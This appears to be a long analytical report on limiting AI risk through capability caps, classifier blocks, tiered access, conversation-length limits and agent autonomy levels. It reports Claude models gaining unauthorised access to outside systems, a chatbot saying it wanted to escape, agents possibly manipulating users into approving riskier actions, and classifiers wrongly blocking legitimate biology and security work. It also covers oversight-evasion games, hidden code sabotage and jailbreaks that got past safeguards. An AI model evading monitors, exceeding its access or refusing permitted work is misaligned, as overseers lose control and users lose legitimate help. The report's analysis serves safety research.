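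The nine failures in 43 came from hacking tasks with the safeguards off, which few users set, so they don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. In all four, the model had been falsely told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Dividing 4 by 481 million would greatly understate the danger, because most of the other transcripts gave the model no opportunity to gain such access.

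### METR's review

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a 2026 blog commentary). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

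This is probably the best expert support for the idea that weaker models are safer. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it matters much less whether it would try. But this margin existed because the models weren't capable enough yet, not because Anthropic had held them back to a level it had shown to be safe, and a more capable model could remove the protection.

METR also doubted that anyone would notice when that happened. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways the assessment could be wrong: models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes,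 recognise tests more often, or change suddenly as they grow.

Arguing that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also requires good measurements of those capabilities. In November METR reported that such measurements are getting harder to make, at least for AI research. Meanwhile, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the relevant abilities were improving quickly, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

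Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. METR's evidence for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, was even weaker in one respect. In its review of that model's sabotage risk, METR (2026) drew some of its confidence from weeks of use without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence against frequent trouble, but it does not rule out rare failures, such as the loss of Challenger after the Shuttle had flown 24 times.

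### Whether a weaker overseer can catch a stronger model

The closest thing to a stress-failure curve for AI comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to escape oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop it. They used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, as a measure of its general ability. From the results, they gave every model separate ratings as a Houdini and as a Guard in each game, using the Elo system from chess:

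chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini rating − Guard rating)/400))

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind and 9% when it is 400 points behind. The researchers then fitted lines showing how the ratings in each game change with general ability.

| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of a more capable Houdini | Effect of a more capable Guard | Oversight success at a general gap of 400 |
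|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among six players | Houdini does better | Guard improves faster than Houdini | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Little change | Guard does better | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden sabotage in a program | Houdini does better | Little change | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | Little change | Guard does better | 9.4% |

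The success rates already include the benefit of a strategy in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, and Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game. Success generally fell as the gap widened, and the 51.7% in Debate is barely better than even odds.

Like the Arrhenius formula, this method predicts a failure rate under conditions nobody has tested. Electronics testers use the formula to extrapolate to gentler conditions than they tested, whereas Engels and colleagues extrapolate to wider gaps. Their models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a maximum gap of 274 points, so the estimates for a gap of 400 depend partly on extending the fitted lines.

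The games also don't measure how often a model would misbehave without being told to, because the researchers instructed the Houdinis to cheat. The curve therefore shows only the chance of catching an attempt. In Wargames, a third model decided what happened in the story, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping.

If the curves are roughly right, the value of a cap varies widely between games. In Mafia and Backdoor Code, weaker Houdinis have lower ratings. Lowering a Houdini's rating by 100 points would raise a Guard's chance of winning from 10% to about 16%, and a 400-point reduction would raise it to 53%. In Debate and Wargames, weaker Houdinis did about as well as stronger ones, so a cap would have achieved very little.

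Backdoor Code also suggests why weaker models can be safer. The more capable Houdinis succeeded more often because more of their sabotage worked, not because they were better at hiding working sabotage from the Guard. The weaker models were less dangerous because they were less competent, and METR found the same kind of protection in Anthropic's models.

### Where a cap should sit

A weaker model makes more mistakes, so capping capability does more harm than good where mistakes are the main danger. Suppose a strong model gets 1 invoice in 1,000 wrong, a weak one gets 1 in 200 wrong, and each error costs $50. The weak model then costs an extra 20 cents per invoice. But the cap is worth having if the strong model also has a one-in-a-billion chance per invoice of causing a $10 billion disaster that the weak model couldn't cause. That risk adds an expected cost of $10 per invoice, fifty times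 the extra cost of the weak model's mistakes.

The two models break even if the chance of disaster is 1 in 50 billion per task. No audit could measure a rate that low, so the choice depends on judging which disasters a model is capable of causing. This favours a cap just below the level at which one failure could be catastrophic, with a buffer for errors in measuring capability. A much lower cap adds mistakes and removes little further danger, much as a relay becomes less reliable when it carries too little current.

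Developers should probably exempt models that monitor other models from capability limits, as long as the monitors can't act on their own. In the games Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra capability helped the Guard (the overseer) more than the Houdini (the model being overseen). Based on those results, lowering both by the same amount would make oversight worse.

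## Releasing a model with some abilities removed or blocked

Capping a model's general capability makes it worse at every task, so developers of the strongest models have mostly preferred to hold back a few dangerous abilities, mainly in hacking and biology. They can train a model that never acquires these abilities, or train one that has them and block access to them.

A model that lacks an ability is like a lorry with a small engine, while a model whose ability is blocked is like a lorry with a larger engine held back by an electronic limiter. Both lorries may have a top speed of 90 km/h, but if the limiter fails, the second can reach 150. An absent ability in that way resembles a lower rating. A blocked ability is only as safe as its block, which many people are trying to get past.

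### One model under two names

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two sets of rules. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos.

Fable's blocks depend on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what the user asks and what the model writes. They block high-risk security work, such as penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and most biology research, according to Pogorelec's (2026) *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In most of Anthropic's apps, a less capable model then answers the user, Opus 4.8 for security and Opus 5 for biology. Developers who build their own products on Fable have to set up this fallback themselves, according to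 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The block reduces performance on other subjects very little. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scores 58.7%. If Anthropic had kept the stronger model to itself and offered the public only Opus 5.5, the best model available to ordinary users would have scored 16.6 points below Mythos 5.2 on this test, instead of 0.7.

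### The requests in the margin

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for part of this system. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for the first version of Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier gives every request a suspicion score. Harmful requests average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and harmless ones average 30 with a standard deviation of 15. If the classifier blocks everything above 60, it misses 2.3% of harmful requests and blocks 2.3% of harmless ones. Lowering the cut-off to 50 reduces the misses to about 0.1% but blocks 9% of harmless requests. To block only 2.3% of harmless requests again without missing more harmful ones, the developer needs a better classifier,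 for instance one that reduces the standard deviation of harmless scores from 15 to 10.

Anthropic sorted security requests into four classes. Fable 5 was meant to block everything in the worst class, such as ransomware, and the riskier work that professionals do every day, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). It blocked a large fraction of requests in a milder class, which includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. It was supposed to allow debugging and routine fixes but sometimes blocked them.

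When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with a wrongful one was lower (The Hacker News, 2026). Biologists were affected far more than the average suggests, because the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly helping students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable still declined requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left it unusable for professional drug development.

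Fable 5.2 then produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in security and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That is possible if the classifiers have become more accurate, just as better soil data allowed a smaller safety factor for the North Sea pile. But a developer can also reduce blocks by deciding to allow more. Anthropic says Fable 5.1, for example, permitted some searching for software flaws that Fable 5 had blocked. Outsiders can see from the fall in blocks how much less the margin restricts users, but they would also need the rates of missed harmful requests before and after the change to know whether it still protects as well.

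In June, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Anthropic later found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, down to the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had got into the safety margin but not past it, so the margin had worked as intended. The company still trained a new classifier that stops the technique more than 99% of the time, though it admits that the classifier flags more harmless coding requests.

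### Who gets the blocked abilities

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up three levels of access for security professionals in October. The programme's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, gives the conditions:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | 2 days |
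| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | 2 weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None set |

The US government helps review applications for the Specialized tier. All three tiers forbid extortion and the mass destruction of data, among other things. Anthropic's enterprise customers can also have Mythos scan their code through a separate product, without joining a tier.

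OpenAI has a similar arrangement but has published less detail about it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rated Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to the advanced security abilities first, then extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious connection to security.

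Tiered access shifts some of the risk from the classifier to the vetting. A criminal who can't fool Fable might instead steal the login of someone with Red Team access. Anthropic requires organisations in that tier to run background checks, use logins that resist phishing, and replace their access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. The Defense tier is easier to enter and has no default limit on users, but it doesn't cover writing exploits. This sensibly limits the most dangerous abilities to the fewest people, but neither company has published how often its vetting lets the wrong person in.

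### How much the blocks hold back

AISI's December test shows the hacking ability that OpenAI's safeguards are meant to block. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. Experts spent five months on it, and AISI expected it to withstand attacks for some time, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computation.

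Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons not to equate the hacking test with an attack on a real company. No security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards that are on in public use.

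In Anthropic's internal evaluation of its model Fable 5, classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on tasks that make up a real attack, although nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. An outside partner also tested them with 30 publicly known jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards), and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests.

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden security requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But a high refusal rate for single requests can still be poor protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. The true figure is probably much lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI's classifiers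 and account monitoring would catch some of what the model fails to refuse.

A block can also fail abruptly. A universal jailbreak, which opens up a whole class of attacks, could give a stranger most of what AISI saw, whereas a capacitor running slightly above its derated voltage wears out slightly sooner. Anthropic reported on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it thinks making any model completely jailbreak-proof is probably impossible.

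### Leaving the knowledge out

Blocks give even less protection once someone has stolen a copy of the model, because they can run it without the classifiers. Training a model to refuse doesn't help much either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model anyone can download, for under $200 of computation.

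Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is harder to undo than suppressing it after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper, O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions chosen as a stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons, but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times what models withstood when developers had only tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

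This is the nearest thing in AI to a small engine with a measured rating, because O'Brien and colleagues measured how much effort the protection withstood. But the filtered models could use the missing information when it was put in the prompt, so an agent with a search engine could recover much of what the filter removed, if it is online. The models were also small by current standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it retained.

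Filters also make mistakes, and a capable model may be able to learn from a few dangerous documents among billions. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, also from 2025, Shilov and colleagues tested a method meant to tolerate these mistakes better. They confined most of what a model learned from biology text to a dedicated set of parameters, then erased those parameters. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, mislabelled text affected this method less than it affected filtering. Undoing the removal took seven times as many training steps as undoing an older method of unlearning, which alters a finished model to suppress some of its knowledge.

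Removal has a commercial drawback that probably explains why Anthropic relies on blocks for its strongest model. A model that never learned virology is of no use to a vaccine laboratory, so a developer that wanted to serve both the public and vetted scientists would have to train two models, or at least finish training one differently. With blocks, it can train one model and sell it under two names. Hacking ability would also be harder to remove than knowledge of virology, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing it.

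### Access in proportion to capability

Toh and Jain want regulators, instead of developers, to decide who may use which model. They propose three tiers. Models for learning would be deliberately limited and open to anyone, even anonymously. Models for research would require more identification as they became more capable, and frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations. A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record:

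tier = the highest tier that any of the four indicates

A modest tutoring program that could act for long periods without supervision might therefore be placed in the top tier because of its autonomy alone. This is a sound precaution, since one weakness can be enough to make a system unsafe, but it could also be very wasteful. Any system offered for operational use in aviation is at least Tier 3, so on a literal reading the rule would cover a simple program that sorts an airline's maintenance emails.

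Above the tiers, Toh and Jain add a capability ceiling that no system should exceed, whoever is using it. Below the ceiling, permitted access narrows as capability rises, reaching zero at the ceiling. They also express this as a risk calculation, in which a regulator grants the widest access that keeps expected harm under a chosen limit. The form is right and resembles the IAPS approach to thresholds, but the paper gives no value for the ceiling or the risk limit, and its curves are illustrations that aren't based on measurements.

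The scheme doesn't settle whether a model's capability includes abilities behind a block, and this matters for Fable 5.2. If blocked abilities count, Fable is as capable as Mythos and belongs in the top tier, so Anthropic could not offer it to the public. If they don't count, a regulator has to judge how reliable the block is, and the proposal offers no way to quantify that. The proposal does include a test of whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate retraining, which favours removal over blocking for any model that people can download.

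Toh and Jain acknowledge that their scheme would concentrate power, that models leak, and that some developers will publish theirs anyway. They expect the scheme to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to stop it. Companies that host models already do much of what Toh and Jain propose. The biggest change would be that developers could no longer publish models near the frontier for anyone to download.

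## Limits on context and conversation length

Limiting the length of a conversation might reduce failures that build up over a long exchange, which blocking dangerous subjects does little to address. Microsoft set a strict limit on the length of conversations with its chatbot Bing Chat in February 2023, then raised it sixfold in less than four months.

### Bing Chat's five-turn limit

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of testers in early February 2023. Microsoft's post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful replies in the wrong tone. Microsoft suspected that the model lost track of which question it was answering and copied the tone of the messages it received.

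During a two-hour conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, that its name was really Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that it was in love with him (Fortune, 2023). Not every failure that week needed a long conversation. Fortune also reports that the chatbot insisted to testers that the year was 2022, a mistake a model can make in its first reply.

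On 17 February Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures suggest that the limit would inconvenience few people, but they don't show how many bad replies it would prevent.

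Microsoft had reported problems in conversations of about 15 or more questions, so a limit of 5 gave a safety factor of about 3. The company began raising the limit four days later, which reduced that factor.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Microsoft's reason or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Most users needed no more than 5 turns |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Users wanted longer chats |
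| 24 February | 6 | 100 | An increase it had promised on 21 February |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | A confirmation on Twitter |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | "Steady progress with quality of experience" |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | An announcement on Twitter |
| 26 March | 20 | 200 | A weekend trial "to see how things go" |
| June | 30 | 300 | An announcement on Twitter |

When Microsoft first raised the limit, its post *The new Bing and Edge* described the problem as a handful of cases that internal testing would not typically find. Fortune reports, however, that Sydney had rattled users before the launch. Executives announced most of the later increases in brief posts. Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023) noted that the post announcing ten turns gave no specifics. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* took the earlier increase to eight as a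 sign that a technical fix was working, but evidence that the fix worked should have come before the increase.

OnMSFT (2023) reported that by 13 March users could have 15 turns in a conversation, the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble a month before. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* covers the last increase in the table. The new limit was twice the length at which trouble had been reported in February, a factor of 0.5. Microsoft had been changing the system since February, so trouble may no longer have started at 15 questions.

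Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes how the company simulated conversations with the chatbot and used GPT-4 to label the harmful ones. Repeating this at 5, 10, 20 and 30 turns would have shown how the failure rate changed with conversation length. Microsoft's February posts about the limit don't give a failure rate for any length.

In September 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, wrote that nobody reached 30 turns. According to Search Engine Roundtable (2023), he said the limit now mainly slowed down bots and reminded people to start a new conversation. If users never reached the limit, it did not protect them. Microsoft removed the turn limit for commercial customers in April 2024.

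### Safeguards that weaken over time

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The company was responding to recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, it also faced a lawsuit that week from Maria and Matt Raine, a Californian couple who say that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam.

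In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and introduce parental controls. The plans in the post did not include a limit on conversation length. ChatGPT already showed reminders to take a break during long sessions, which eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* describes as gentle nudges. OpenAI (2025) also describes a more protected version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as under 18.

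OpenAI later trained its models to notice warning signs that emerge gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It does not give the starting rates, so it is unclear how much unsafe responses fell. A 50% improvement from 40% to 60% safe responses would cut failures by a third, while one from 60% to 90% would cut them by three quarters.

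In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave it excerpts of up to 20 messages and had another model judge its next reply. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. With 350 earlier messages from the same conversation added, the failure rate rose to 41.1%. Cutting the history back to the short excerpt would therefore have prevented only about a quarter of the failures that occurred with the longer history.

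These rates don't apply to ordinary users, because the researchers chose harmful conversations. Older models had also written most of the chatbot's side, and GPT-5.4 might never have let those conversations go so far. Copying earlier replies does not fully explain the decline, though. After Moore and colleagues controlled for how often those replies had shown the same behaviour, each extra 100 messages still made the model about 4 percentage points less likely to discourage harm.

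*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models became substantially more likely to comply with harmful requests when a user kept trying after being refused.

### How accuracy falls

A five-turn limit comes too late to prevent much of the damage from ordinary mistakes. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. For example, a maths problem about making snowballs became five messages. The first asked how long the job would take, and later ones gave the rate, the target and the number that melt.

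Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when the model received it all at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message brought scores back to 95% of the original, so the new wording was not the main problem. The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. The models often guessed at missing details, answered too soon and then relied too heavily on the wrong answer.

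In a smaller experiment with two models, this happened even when Laban and colleagues split the instruction into just two pieces. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real medical questions, GPT-5's score had a similar early drop, from 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions to 59.0 by their third.

Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, measured the effect of much longer contexts on AI agents. They kept each task the same but increased the amount of material in the files, emails and databases that the agent had to search. The table gives the percentage of tasks that four models completed:

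| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

These models are about a year old, and newer ones may well do better. The figures also exaggerate the effect of length itself, because tasks with more material also require more work. In one task, an agent searching a shop's catalogue of more than 200 products looked at the first 100, found no match and stopped. Claude Opus 4.5 could also hold only 200,000 tokens at once, so the largest tasks didn't fit.

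### Choosing a limit from the curves

Someone who wanted Claude Opus 4.5 to complete at least 80% of these tasks could use the table to set a limit of 32,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 falls short of 80% even at 8,000 tokens.

This doesn't work for the much lower failure rates that safety usually requires. Zeng and colleagues ran 75 trials at each length. At 8,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 96% of them, failing three, so its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 89% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Electronics testers can use the Arrhenius formula to extrapolate from tests at higher temperatures, but nobody has an equally well-tested formula for context length.

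Length may be the wrong stress to measure. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested five small models on finding facts in a text. Neutral filler did little harm, and one model stayed at least 97% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens. But a few sentences that contradicted the correct information could remove most of a model's accuracy. Larger models may behave differently. The task matters too, since *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) found that irrelevant text harmed multi-step reasoning far more than looking up a single fact. A fixed token limit would therefore be too strict for some uses and too loose for others.

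Long conversations also contain more failures because they contain more replies. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for habits such as flattery, found that models broke at least one rule in a larger share of conversations than of single queries, partly for this reason. Suppose every reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, regardless of conversation length. The chance of at least one harmful reply is then about 5% in 5 turns and 26% in 30. But a user who asks 30 questions faces the same total risk in six short conversations as in one long one. A session limit reduces that risk only if replies get worse as the conversation goes on, or if the limit makes people use the chatbot less. Microsoft's daily limit could reduce risk by reducing use, even if conversation length made no difference.

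### Summarising and starting again

A short limit reduces a model's usefulness most in coding and research, where it may need a lot of material. The web-design conversations in *FronTalk* (2026) can easily exceed 100,000 tokens, and a limit of 10,000 would discard at least nine tenths of a conversation that long. One of Laban and colleagues' tasks was to summarise about twenty documents, which ran to tens of thousands of tokens and would not have fitted within that limit.

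Reducing a model's context can improve its performance. *FronTalk* reports that Claude Sonnet 4's score on one measure rose from 42.0 to 47.8 when its context limit was cut from 30,000 tokens to 10,000. The model scored 76.1 when it received its instructions in a single turn, so organising the information well helped much more than shortening the context.

Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then taking the result to a new conversation. In their tests, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the instructions piece by piece. Repeating all of them at the end of the same conversation, with the model's earlier wrong answers still in context, raised the score to 76.6. Giving them together in a new conversation raised it to 90.9, close to the 93.0 the model scored with the original instruction.

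Automatic summaries helped less in Zeng and colleagues' agent tests. At 128,000 tokens, summarising the history changed GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 36.0% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 21.3% to 24.0%. Each change is two tasks out of 75, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 30.7% when they could write code that searched the data and returned only the result, so that they didn't have to read all of it into their context.

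Starting a new conversation can also erase warning signs. A question that looks harmless by itself may be alarming if the user talked about suicide in an earlier conversation. OpenAI's 2026 update therefore lets ChatGPT carry short safety notes from one conversation to another in rare, high-risk cases. In the company's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. With a five-turn limit and no such notes, the model would lose any record of a user's distress each time the conversation restarted.

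## Limits on how long and how freely AI agents act

An AI agent can delete files or send emails itself, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it. The agent's operator therefore has to decide how much it may do before a person reviews its work.

### Permission, tools and budgets

A permission prompt stops an agent from taking an action until the user allows it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows a prompt before each action by default, but users can turn the prompts off. Prompts help only if the user reads them and understands what the agent is about to do.

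Restricting an agent's tools limits the damage it can do even when nobody is watching. An agent with read-only access to a customer database can't delete a customer's record, however long it runs, unless it gains write access some other way. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish this kind of limit from a limit on autonomy, meaning how far developers design an agent to work without its user. A highly autonomous agent might run all day unsupervised, but it can't do much damage if its only tool is a calculator. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approved it. For example, deleting the only copy of a file is permanent even if the user approved it.

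A budget stops an agent after a set number of minutes, steps or dollars. It is a good defence against agents stuck in loops and against large bills. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers run up $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents. But an agent can still do a lot of damage on a small budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to the AI Security Institute's simulated network cost about $50, so a $100 limit would not have prevented it.

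### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely. Feng and colleagues use five levels, defined by the user's role. In their example, a user asks an agent to research the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the model and its tools are the same at every level.

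| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plans the work and starts or approves each action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does some of the tasks | Edits the plan and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice along the way | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
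| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is blocked or reaches a consequential action | Supplies passwords and approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

A developer can therefore hold a strong model at level 2 and still benefit from its skill, which a capability cap would reduce. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test agents and certify the highest level at which each may operate. A certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment, so a developer who added a tool would have to renew it.

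The levels are only a ranking, and nobody has measured how many accidents a developer prevents by choosing level 3 over level 4. Feng and colleagues also worry that bored users will approve whatever a level 4 agent requests, and that an agent with bad goals could gradually persuade users to approve riskier actions. A level 4 agent whose user approves requests carelessly is about as risky as a level 5 agent.

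### Time horizons

An operator deciding how long an agent may work alone would want to know how its failure rate changes with task length. METR measures this for software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, using the method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve falls to 50%.

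Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon may work for much less than ten hours. Its chance of success also varies among tasks near the horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing which tasks were in which group would help an operator more than any time limit.

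Horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

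In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is presumably for 50% success. If the length at 80% success is still between a fifth and a quarter of that, it would now be about 8 to 10 hours.

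These figures come from tasks that a computer can mark. The update also included work that needs judgement, such as designing new tests for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

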